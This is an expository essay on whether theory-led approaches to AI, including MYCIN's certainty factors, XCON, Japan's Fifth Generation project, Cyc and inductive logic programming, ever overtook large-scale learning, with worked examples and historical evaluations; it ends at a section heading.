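# The track record of principled alternatives to statistical learning

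## What counts as a principled alternative and as overtaking

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are built by showing a flexible mathematical model a very large number of examples and adjusting it until its outputs are good. Researchers have proposed other approaches since the field began. Some wanted to write knowledge down as logical rules, some wanted to derive learning from probability theory or a mathematical theory of learning, and others wanted to copy the organisation of the brain. They often promised that a design that started from a sound theory would do better than fitting a large model to data. In the 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computation win in the end, but he gave examples rather than a count of how often the alternatives had fulfilled their promise.

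The track record of theory-led designs matters for AI safety planning. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that progress in general capability can come mainly from testing and optimisation, while alignment (getting systems to pursue the aims their designers or humanity intend) depends more on clear concepts and scientific understanding. Tests can show what a system can do, but they are weaker evidence about what it will never do. Some safety programmes therefore want to build AI on a theory that would allow proofs about its behaviour. If theory-led designs have usually fallen behind, those programmes have a problem, because developers may not adopt a safer design that performs much worse.

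### Training a model

A model, in this sense, is a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Google's *Linear regression*, a page from the company's machine learning course, uses the fuel economy of cars as its example. The formula predicts miles per gallon from a car's weight:

miles per gallon = w × (weight in thousands of pounds) + b

Training means finding good values for the parameters, the numbers w and b. The loss measures how good they are. It is a single number that grows as the predictions move away from the truth, such as the average squared error. The usual way to lower the loss is gradient descent, which starts with w and b near zero, calculates the loss, works out which small change in each parameter would reduce it, makes that change, and repeats.

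One step is easy to do by hand for a car that weighs 3,000 pounds and does 20 miles per gallon. With w and b both at zero, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 400. The slope of that error is 2 × (prediction − truth) × 3 = −120 for w, and −40 for b. Moving each value downhill by one hundredth of its slope makes w 1.2 and b 0.4. The prediction rises to 4 and the squared error falls to 256. With a whole set of cars, w eventually falls below zero because heavier cars do fewer miles per gallon. In Google's made-up data set, the loss is lowest, at 5.54, when w is −5.44 and b is 35.94, so the finished model predicts about 19.6 miles per gallon for a 3,000-pound car.

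Developers train a neural network in the same way, with a far longer formula. Most of its parameters are "weights", the strengths of the connections between simple units arranged in layers. In an image model, the first layers may learn to detect edges and the later ones faces, without anyone writing a rule for either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

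In the car example, the straight-line model's loss has a single lowest point, and gradient descent will find it. A neural network's loss has a more complicated shape, and, as Nguyen notes, classical reasoning suggested that gradient descent would get stuck at a poor solution. In practice it works very well, for reasons that theorists have only partly explained. The dominant method therefore has no guarantee that training will find a good solution, and guarantees are one of the things that theory-led approaches have offered.

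A low loss on the training examples is not enough, because a flexible model can memorise them. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the trained model on those. A benchmark is a standard test of this kind, with fixed data and a fixed measure of success. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into machine learning's "iron rule", under which the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best earlier score.

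### Inductive bias

Examples alone never determine what a learner should conclude from them. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) takes its definition of bias from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 used the word for "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples. Bias in this sense is usually called inductive bias.

The line y = x and the curve y = x² both pass through (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a learner that has seen only those two points has no evidence for one over the other. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. A learner that considers only straight lines will answer 3, and that restriction is its inductive bias. The learner needs very little data if the truth is a straight line. But if the truth is y = x², the restriction will hurt its accuracy however much data it gets, as *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points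 out in a similar example.

The restriction to straight lines is a hard bias because it rules some answers out. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the convolutional network as the standard example of a hard bias in practice. This design for image recognition applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it treats a shape in one corner the same way as a shape in the middle. A soft bias permits every answer but penalizes some of them. Wilson's example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows for the higher-order ones, so the fitted curve stays straight until the data require a bend.

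Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-order one and a fifteenth-order one with the penalty, on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalised version matched or beat the others every time. This shows that flexibility and a preference for simplicity can go together, but the problems were small curves, so the result alone is little evidence about large networks. Wilson also cites a more telling finding from other researchers. After training, transformers, the more general design behind most current models, can treat shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks, which have that consistency built in.

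Large neural networks thus have inductive biases too. The two sides differ in where their assumptions come from and how firmly those assumptions constrain the learner when the data contradict them.

### The trouble with "statistical"

The term "statistical learning" is too broad to name the method that the alternatives had to beat, because it also covers kernel methods, which were a rival to neural networks. Nguyen divides the history of AI into symbolic AI, classical statistical learning and deep learning. Researchers in classical statistical learning chose models simple enough to analyse, and proved limits on how badly those models could do on new data. Kernel methods belong to this second category, since they learn from data and come directly from statistical learning theory. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and stands in for a fixed set of features.

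Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, says the practical difference between older learning methods and deep networks is how the data is prepared. With the older methods, people had to turn a medical scan into terms such as "inflammation" before training, whereas a deep network takes in the raw image.

A probabilistic method can also be a principled alternative to statistical learning. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes the Bayesian networks that Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s, which update degrees of belief as evidence comes in. Pearl imagined human experts defining the relationships in these networks, so that a system could show the reasons for its conclusions. He has since criticised current AI as "just fitting a curve to data".

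"Large-scale learning" is a clearer term than "statistical learning". It means fitting general-purpose models, today neural networks, to large data sets with much computation. A principled alternative is an approach whose design follows from an explicit theory (from logic, probability, learning theory or neuroscience) and whose proponents offered it as better than large-scale learning. The first condition excludes genetic algorithms, which were fashionable in the 1990s. They borrowed the vocabulary of evolution, but vocabulary alone is not a theory that dictates a design, and Haigh regards them as essentially a well-established kind of step-by-step optimisation. The second condition excludes convolutional networks, which embody an idea about images but which their developers presented as better neural networks, not as a replacement for neural networks. Calling an approach principled is not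 praise, since a design can follow strictly from a theory that is wrong about the problem.

### Who was the incumbent

Theorists, more than proponents of data-driven methods, were the establishment in AI's first decades. Haigh writes that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability. They manipulated symbols according to rules that people had written.

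Textbooks indicate how complete this dominance was. Haigh's companion column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, reports that Patrick Winston's 1977 book, the most widely adopted early textbook, never mentioned neural networks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that attempts to build learning programs from random networks had not met "with any degree of success".

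Most specialists in the 1970s thought that a program needed knowledge of the world to make sense of language. For example, "flies" is a verb in "time flies like an arrow" but a noun in "fruit flies like a banana", and telling the two apart requires knowing that fruit flies exist and time flies do not. Fred Jelinek's speech recognition group at IBM challenged this view. It left such knowledge out and estimated from a large amount of text how likely one word was to follow another. Electronic text was scarce, and the group's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, although a mainframe needed all night to process each sentence. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in mainstream research on parsing,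 the analysis of sentence structure. Neural networks stayed marginal until the 2010s.

Historians put the end of the symbolic era at different dates. *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025) describes the symbolic view as dominant throughout the second half of the twentieth century, well after Haigh thinks AI researchers were losing faith in it. Part of the difference is that *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* covers how people understood thinking in linguistics and cognitive science as well as in AI, and a view of the mind can remain influential after people stop using the software it inspired.

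Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018), in *Neurons spike back*, tried to measure the balance between neural networks and symbolic methods from citations. They searched for keywords such as "deep learning" and "expert system", found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic methods, and plotted the ratio of cited works over time. The method suits a comparison of two approaches, but neither keyword list contains kernel methods or hidden Markov models, the technique behind IBM's speech system. The plot can therefore miss much of the work that replaced hand-written rules in language processing.

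In 1980 there was hardly any large-scale learning for rule-based approaches to outperform, so for them, being overtaken meant losing a position they already held. They still count as principled alternatives because their advocates believed that explicit knowledge was the way to intelligence. Some still believe this. Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, maintains that a few hundred well-chosen rules can equal a skilled professional's decisions.

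### Judging a case

A case can count for or against principled alternatives only if it has three things: a dated promise from people who backed the approach, a task on which each attempt can be judged a success or a failure, and a dated result. Without the dated promise, people could shrink the claim afterwards to fit what happened. Without the task, it is hard to say whether an approach failed. Artificial life, a movement of the early 1990s that hoped to build a general science of living systems in software, attracted much interest and then faded, but it would be hard to name a task at which it failed.

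A demonstration does not count as a result here. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis, answered typed questions about a table of toy blocks and resolved pronouns correctly in a dialogue that textbooks reprinted for decades. Winograd later said that the dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked robustly, even in its small world of blocks.

Benchmarks are a better source, but Nguyen lists several faults: test questions leak into the training data, image classifiers recognise a cow by the grass behind it, and a small change in the choice of tasks can reorder the ranking of methods. A fair comparison also tests an approach on the task and measure for which its backers promoted it. If they promised that it would need fewer examples, or that its reasoning would be open to inspection, a table of accuracy scores doesn't measure what they promised.

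Five labels describe how a case can turn out. An approach overtook if it became the leading method on the tasks its backers promoted it for and has stayed so. It had a temporary lead if it led for some years before another method passed it, and no lead if it never led. It has a niche if it remains a preferred method for a bounded kind of problem. It was absorbed if it survives as a component of systems built on large-scale learning, or as an idea inside them. More than one label can apply, as when an approach loses a temporary lead but keeps a niche. Only overtaking fulfils the original promise, although a niche can be very valuable to the people who work in it.

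Such verdicts can go out of date. Neural networks, now the dominant approach, are the best example. In 1983 a fair observer would have labelled them "no lead". Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, with its 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights, was more than twenty years old. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 how few patterns a single layer of weights could recognise, and a method for training several layers became widely known only after a 1986 paper. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every competitor by a wide margin in ImageNet, the main image recognition contest. Some approach that looks finished today could also recover. But a promise with no deadline can never be shown to have failed, so a verdict has to rest on what an approach's backers had delivered by a stated date, and should note that the approach could revive.

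Judging enough cases this way makes it possible to estimate a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which something happened. Someone who wants to know whether a planned bridge will open on time can start with the share of earlier bridges that did, before studying the plans. The reference class is the set of past cases chosen as comparable. The share for all bridges may be quite different from the share for long bridges over deep water, so anyone who quotes a base rate has to defend the choice of class as well as the count.

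## Expert systems, the Fifth Generation project and Cyc

The earliest cases come from symbolic AI, whose researchers thought that a useful program needed a large stock of knowledge about its subject. Each expert system contained such knowledge for one narrow field. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build computers based on logic, and the American Cyc project set out to write down common sense.

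### How a rule-based system reasons

An expert system gives specialist advice by applying rules that its builders collected from specialists. Its knowledge base holds the facts and rules, and its inference engine is the general code that applies them. The best-documented example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s. It advised doctors on antibiotics for patients with serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism.

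Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes each fact as an object, an attribute and a value, plus a number for how certain it is. For example, the identity (attribute) of organism 1 (object) is Pseudomonas (value), with certainty 0.8. A typical rule is that if the organism is Gram-negative (a result from a standard staining test), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is Bacteroides.

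An engine can chain such rules together in two directions, which *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* illustrates with letters. Suppose the rules are "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". Forward chaining starts from the data. A is true, so B is true, so C is true. Backward chaining starts from the question, which here is whether C is true. The engine looks up the rules that conclude C, which require B, and then the rules that conclude B, which require A, so it prompts the user for A.

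MYCIN mostly worked backward from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, the engine retrieved every rule with a conclusion about identity, including the Bacteroides rule, and checked the conditions one by one. If it had no value for a condition, it made finding that value a new goal and retrieved the rules for it. It displayed a question to the doctor only when the rules could not supply the answer, and if the doctor did not know, it skipped the rule.

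This design made it easy for MYCIN to explain its reasoning. A doctor who typed WHY in reply to a question saw the rule that the engine was evaluating, and typing WHY again showed the goal that the rule served. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Doctors could therefore inspect MYCIN's reasoning, as its builders had promised.

### Certainty factors

Medical rules are seldom certain. The MYCIN team first planned to attach probabilities to them, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, but instead developed its own scheme of certainty factors, which range from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule has several conditions, the engine multiplies the lowest of their certainty factors by the rule's own factor. The Bacteroides rule has a factor of 0.6, so if the stain and the shape are certain but growth without oxygen has a factor of 0.5, the rule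 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

Two rules may support the same conclusion. If their contributions are X and Y, both positive, the combined factor is:

X + Y × (1 − X)

If two pieces of evidence contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the first leaves a gap of 0.4 below certainty and the second closes half of that gap, giving 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The reverse order gives the same total, 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. No amount of uncertain evidence can push the total past 1.

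The formula resembles probability theory but leaves out how likely a conclusion was before the evidence came in. Adams gives an example with two diagnoses in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*. The evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 0.9 and that of the second from 0.2 to 0.8. The first is still more likely, but its certainty factor is only 0.5, because it gained 0.1 of a possible 0.2. The second gained 0.6 of a possible 0.8, so its certainty factor is 0.75. A program that ranks diagnoses by certainty factor will therefore put the less probable one first.

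The formula also does not account for overlap between clues. If two symptoms nearly always occur together, the second adds little once a doctor has seen the first. Probability theory handles this by using the frequency of the pair in patients with and without the disease, but MYCIN's formula does not include those frequencies. Ten rules with a factor of 0.2 each combine to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, even if all ten describe the same underlying fact.

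Adams showed that the formula follows from probability theory if the clues are independent of one another, both in the whole population and within the groups with and without the disease. But that assumption severely restricts the numbers. If one patient in eleven has a disease and one clue has a strength of 0.7, a second independent clue can have a strength of no more than about 0.04, because anything higher would push the probability of disease above 1. MYCIN's experts chose their numbers freely and favoured 0.8 and 0.2. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, later found a broader set of probabilistic readings, but these also needed independence assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Heckerman and Shortliffe, in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, recommended belief networks (also called Bayesian networks) as the better-founded successor.

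The team repaired the scheme as problems turned up. At first the program subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring a conclusion to 0.999, and a single contrary rule of strength 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold for treating a conclusion as known. Van Melle changed the formula to divide the difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two numbers, which gives 0.199 ÷ 0.2, or about 0.99. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had pressed the team to say whether it was modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. The team instead wanted a program that made good decisions and that doctors could follow.

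In 1979 William Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much MYCIN's certainty factors mattered by rounding them to coarser scales and running ten meningitis cases. With steps of 0.2, the recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, it stayed the same in seven, although the list of suspected organisms changed in nine. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, and one drug often covers several organisms, so errors in the arithmetic rarely changed the prescription. The recommendations depended mostly on the medical content of the rules. The results support MYCIN more than they support its method, since Adams warned that the same flaws would matter in many other fields.

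### MYCIN against the specialists

The main evaluation, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), used ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. Five faculty specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN received. MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten prescriptions per case. Eight outside specialists judged them all without knowing who had written which or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

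| Source of the prescriptions | Judged acceptable (out of 80 ratings) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 3 |

MYCIN's 52 ratings come to 65%, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the faculty specialists. It led the best of them by only two ratings, over just ten cases, which is too little evidence to show that it was better than a leading specialist. The judges also disagreed considerably. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, four of the eight judges would have prescribed exactly what it recommended. MYCIN probably performed about as well as good specialists on a hard and narrow task, which was remarkable for the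 1970s.

According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the team wanted to show that symbolic rules were sufficient for medical problems that researchers had mostly tackled with statistical and numerical methods. But the study compared the program only with human prescribers, so it doesn't show whether rules did better than a statistical program would have.

MYCIN never went into use on a hospital ward, although the team had planned to test it there. The team retired its infectious disease rules in 1978, a year before the evaluation came out. Good advice was evidently not enough for adoption, and Yu and colleagues listed cost, legal implications and acceptability to doctors as open questions. The inference engine, without the medical rules, became EMYCIN, a shell that other teams filled with their own knowledge for tasks in medicine and engineering. *Major Lessons from This Work* says EMYCIN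 suited problems with a predefined list of possible answers, a bounded vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for people to write the rules in reasonable time.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The best-known commercial success of expert systems was a program that configured orders for Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX computers. Digital sold the VAX in many combinations of processors, cabinets, cables and other parts, and an order that lacked a part could delay delivery. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote the program, first called R1 and later XCON. It took a customer's order, added any missing parts and worked out where everything should go, chaining forward from the order to the finished layout. Digital began using it in 1980.

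XCON, a rule-based system, led on the task for which its backers had promoted it. *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*, a 1989 article by Virginia Barker, Dennis O'Connor and colleagues, put the net return from XCON and its sister systems at more than $40 million a year. The estimate is the company's own, but Digital had relied on the software for most of a decade, which is better evidence than a demonstration.

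XCON needed constant maintenance. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about a dozen each working day. The rules had to keep up with changing products, and the rule base was becoming harder to modify safely as it grew. Digital responded with a stricter method for organising the rules. The $40 million figure is net of costs, so the upkeep was evidently worth paying for, but XCON was a very favourable case. A manufacturer knows its own parts, the right answer is usually clear, and avoiding one error in an expensive order can save enough to fund a lot of rule-writing.

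### The Fifth Generation project

From 1982 to 1992, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry spent about ¥54 billion on the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer to run expert systems. The ministry set up an institute in Tokyo for the project, known as ICOT, with Kazuhiro Fuchi as head of research. The project's planners hoped for machines that could reason over large bodies of knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language.

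The planners of the Fifth Generation project chose logic programming as its foundation. In logic programming, a person writes facts and rules, and the computer answers questions by looking for a proof, whereas in most programming the person writes instructions for the computer to carry out in order. Suppose the facts are that Ann is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cy, and the rule is that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y who is a parent of Z. Asked for a grandparent of Cy, the computer looks for a parent of Cy, finds Ben, looks for a parent of Ben, and finds Ann.

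Such a search often splits into branches. If a question has a hundred possible answers, a hundred processors could in principle check one each. ICOT therefore expected logic to give programmers a clean way to express knowledge and engineers an easy way to use many processors together.

The project built most of what it had set out to build. By 1992 ICOT and its industrial partners had a parallel logic language called KL1, an operating system written in it, and five prototype "parallel inference machines", the largest with 512 processors. But KL1 left out part of the logic so that programs would run efficiently. Once a KL1 program commits to a rule, it can't go back and try another, so programmers had to write the search procedures that logic programming was supposed to provide.

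Foreign computer scientists evaluated the results in June 1992. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged the project "an outstanding success". He mainly praised its use of logic as one efficient framework for designing both machines and software, the enormous gains from parallel processing, and the efficiency of writing software in logic. He also tested some of the project's major hypotheses, found them sound, and recommended keeping ICOT going for a limited period. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, says that most foreign researchers regarded the vision as a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure.

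Both men had close ties to the work. Bibel had shared Fuchi's vision since they talked at a conference in 1979, and Tick had spent a year at ICOT as a visiting researcher. They knew the engineering better than most, and their ties don't make them wrong about it. But Bibel's main points are all about building and programming the machines, not about tasks a user wanted done, such as translating a document or diagnosing a fault. The evaluators noticed that nobody would buy the hardware, since ordinary processors were improving so fast that a specialised machine had little time to pay for itself. They gave less weight to the more basic difficulty that even a computer that draws conclusions quickly needs knowledge to draw them from, and somebody has to write that knowledge. The Fifth Generation project had hopes for knowledge and language, but it never led in either.

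### Cyc and the case for writing down common sense

Japan's plans alarmed American computer companies, and several of them formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in Austin, Texas. Douglas Lenat started Cyc there in 1984. He was known for AM and EURISKO, two programs that searched for new mathematical concepts and new rules of thumb. Both made interesting discoveries but then stopped finding new ones. Lenat concluded that they lacked the broad background knowledge that people use to come up with new ideas.

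Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argued for supplying that knowledge by hand. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A reader can tell this only by knowing about police and demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such questions, so a program would need common sense before it could read and could not get it from reading. He thought machine learning had the same problem, because learning happens "at the fringe of what one already knows".

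The proposed solution was for people to type in about a million pieces of common sense. That would be enough for the system to start gathering further knowledge in the mid-1990s, by reading and by machine learning. Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd, who started the work with him, knew they had little chance of success but saw no alternative.

The entries, or assertions, state things too obvious for an encyclopedia. People have to be awake to eat. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The project's staff wrote them in a formal language in which, leaving out some punctuation, a fact and a rule look like this:

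(isa Manitoba CanadianProvince)

(implies (isa ?X CanadianProvince) (geopoliticalSubdivision Canada ?X))

Under this rule, every Canadian province is a subdivision of Canada. Replacing ?X with Manitoba gives the conclusion that Manitoba is a subdivision of Canada.

Most common sense has exceptions. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. During heart surgery you can see a heart, and in total darkness you can see neither. Cyc handles this with contexts, which are collections of assertions that share the same assumptions. One context assumes healthy, sighted people and good light, and another assumes darkness, so the assertion about noses does not contradict the assertion "You cannot see anything". There can also be a context for stories in which vampires exist. Anyone who moves an assertion to another context has to bring along any assumptions the new context does not share.

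Cyc first used certainty factors but later abandoned them. Lenat had seen builders of expert systems adjust the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule would slightly outrank another. This becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most assertions as true by default and weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.

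### What Cyc's logic had to give up

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to see finding correct inferences as the main problem. If a language is expressive enough for a sentence such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", no procedure can both find every valid conclusion and finish in reasonable time. By 1995 Lenat had given up on finding every valid conclusion to keep the language expressive and the speed tolerable.

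The team eventually wrote more than a thousand specialised inference programs, each quick at one kind of problem. They also had a fully general program that could in principle handle anything in the language, but it was so slow that Cyc ran faster without it, and they had switched it off by 2010. Lenat openly defended such compromises and advised builders to be formal for practical reasons, not aesthetic ones. The compromises were sensible engineering, but they left much of Cyc's performance dependent on special cases that people had written one at a time. Logic gave Cyc a notation and the ability to show its reasoning.

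### The predictions and the bill

Accounts of how much work Lenat originally expected range from 350 to 1,000 person-years, but his first published plan, which he wrote with Mayank Prakash and Shepherd in 1985, gives 150. They planned to encode 400 encyclopedia articles by 1988 and about 30,000 by 1993, and then start using the system. A typical article was one paragraph long and took about a day to encode, so 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years at 200 working days a year.

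By 1995, according to Lenat, Cyc's builders had put in a person-century of work and entered about a million assertions. This was roughly the critical mass they had specified, reached on schedule and within their estimate. Cyc is an unusually clear test because they had this input and still did not get the result they had predicted.

Lenat's targets for Cyc shifted over time. In 1991 a journalist reported that Lenat expected that in 1994 or 1995, once Cyc had about 10 million facts, it would learn more readily by reading than from its staff. In 1995 he wrote that Cyc was moving toward this transition and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. By 2001 he was forecasting that Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and would have absorbed humanity's written knowledge by about 2011. In 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, and a company called Lucid began to sell it.

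MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes one of the first uses. Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and get a list of candidates with the reasoning behind each choice. The product was useful, and it gave the kind of explanation Lenat had always said logic would provide. But to build it, people had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface, about twenty years after Cyc was supposed to start learning new subjects by reading.

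In *Cyc*, an April 2025 essay presented as an obituary, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. That is about thirteen times the effort estimated in 1985, for a knowledge base thirty times the size originally thought to be the critical mass. The totals also allow a rough check on whether Cyc ever began to teach itself. If it had learned by reading, the human effort per assertion should have fallen close to zero, but it fell by only about a third over almost thirty years. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 assertions per person-year, and the next 29 million took about 1,900, or some 15,000 per person-year. The comparison is crude because some assertions are much easier to write than others.

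Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so. Liu also blames the secrecy of Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the project, for making the system hard to judge. Work for private clients may therefore have gone better than outsiders know. But the original promise was a program that could read and understand the world's libraries, and it would have been hard to keep that achievement secret.

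Lenat's defence of Cyc changed over the years. In 1995 he wrote that nobody knew whether applications could get by with something simpler, and that "the question will be settled empirically". It has been settled for the sentences he used as examples. By 2019 language models, which learn by predicting words in large amounts of text, were resolving about 90% of the best-known set of puzzles like the one about the police and the demonstrators. The central premise of the case for hand-coding, that machines could not learn common sense from text, was wrong. Hardly anyone writes common sense down directly, but text contains enough traces of it for a large model to pick up a great deal.

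In 2023, shortly before his death, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a different argument in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. They accepted that language models were fluent and broad but objected that nobody could rely on them, whereas Cyc could trace each conclusion step by step to the assertions behind it. They listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI should have and proposed a hybrid in which language models would suggest new assertions for Cyc, and Cyc would check the models' output. Cyc would thus become a component for large-scale learning, although Lenat had earlier expected learning to be an extension of Cyc. The 2023 argument is more modest than the 1984 claim and more defensible, because a proof from stated premises is easier to audit than a set of weights. But the proof is only as good as its premises, and it helps only with questions that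 the assertions cover.

### What survived, and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

Rule-based systems are still widely used, though few people now call them AI. Banks, insurers and government agencies use business-rules software to decide whether an application meets a written policy. Manufacturers use configuration software to check that the parts of an order fit together, as XCON did. In both cases the organisation has already decided the rules or designed the parts itself, so programmers don't have to extract rules from an expert's intuition. Users also often need an exact, explainable answer. Expert systems kept this niche after losing the lead they held in commercial AI in the 1980s.

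Elsewhere, expert systems ran into the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. People had to add each new ability by hand, and experts find it hard to state what they know. At Stanford, a doctor explained a piece of medicine in English and a programmer turned it into a rule. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975. By 1978 it had almost 500, Shortliffe notes in *Details of the Consultation System*, and most of the new ones covered a single extra subject, meningitis.

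Experts were supposed to be able to add each rule without thinking about the others, but in practice the rules interacted. Messages from 1976, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, show the team arguing about this. Victor Yu, who wrote the meningitis rules, was using certainty factors as small as 0.05, expecting several together to exceed the threshold of 0.2. Clancey objected that nobody could weigh such weak evidence without considering the whole case. Jan Aikins wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making the program worse. *The Certainty Factor Model* traces the problem to the logic itself. "If A, then B" stays true whatever else is true, but the weight of a clue depends on which other clues are present. Each uncertain rule that an expert added could therefore change the weights that existing rules should have, so the work grew harder as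 the system grew.

The title of Lenat and his co-authors' 1985 plan presented the knowledge acquisition bottleneck as a problem Cyc would overcome, but Cyc became the largest example of it. Other researchers, working on inductive logic programming, kept the logic but tried to have a computer work out the rules from examples so that people would not have to type them in.

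## Inductive logic programming

In inductive logic programming (ILP), a person supplies examples and relevant facts, and a program searches for logical rules that explain the examples. In principle this avoids the bottleneck that held back expert systems, because experts can often recognise a good example of something they can't put into a rule.

### The problem and a worked example

Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, define the usual version of the problem with three inputs: background knowledge B, positive examples and negative examples. The program has to find a set of rules H, called the hypothesis, that meets two conditions:

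B and H together entail every positive example.

B and H together entail no negative example.

"Entail" means that the example must be true if B and H are true. Suppose B says that Ann is a parent of Ben, Ben of Cy, Dot of Eli, and Eli of Flo. The positive examples are that Ann is a grandparent of Cy and Dot is a grandparent of Flo. The negative examples, which are false, are that Ann is a grandparent of Ben and Cy is a grandparent of Ann. The table shows which of these four pairs each candidate rule would count as grandparent and grandchild.

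| X is a grandparent of Z if... | Ann, Cy (should be yes) | Dot, Flo (should be yes) | Ann, Ben (should be no) | Cy, Ann (should be no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| X is a parent of Z | no | no | yes | no |
| X is a parent of someone | yes | yes | yes | no |
| X is a parent of someone, and someone is a parent of Z | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Z is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of X | no | no | no | yes |
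| X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z | yes | yes | no | no |

Only the last rule gets all four pairs right. It also applies to families that were not in the examples.

A program doesn't have to test every candidate rule, because adding a condition to a rule never makes it cover more pairs. "X is a parent of Z" misses both positive examples, so any rule that adds conditions to it will miss them too. Likewise, if a rule covers a negative example, it will still cover that example after conditions are removed. Most ILP systems use this ordering from general to specific to discard rules without testing them.

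The definition also allows a useless hypothesis that just repeats the positive examples. ILP systems therefore usually prefer short hypotheses, which have to generalise.

### How fast the search grows

A predicate is a named property or relation, such as "parent". Suppose the background knowledge contains ten predicates that each relate two things, and a rule may use four variables. Each predicate can take its two variables in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, so there are 160 possible conditions. If the rule's conclusion is fixed, there are 160 possible rules with one condition, 12,880 with up to two, 682,800 with up to three, about 27 million with up to four and about 847 million with up to five.

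Many concepts also need more than one rule. There are about 233 billion ways to pick two different rules from the 682,800. This count is an upper limit because some rules differ only in their variable names, but real problems can be far larger. Cropper and Morel, who derived the general formula, ran experiments with about 10¹⁶ possible rules in *Learning programs by learning from failures* (2020).

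### Progol, Metagol and Popper

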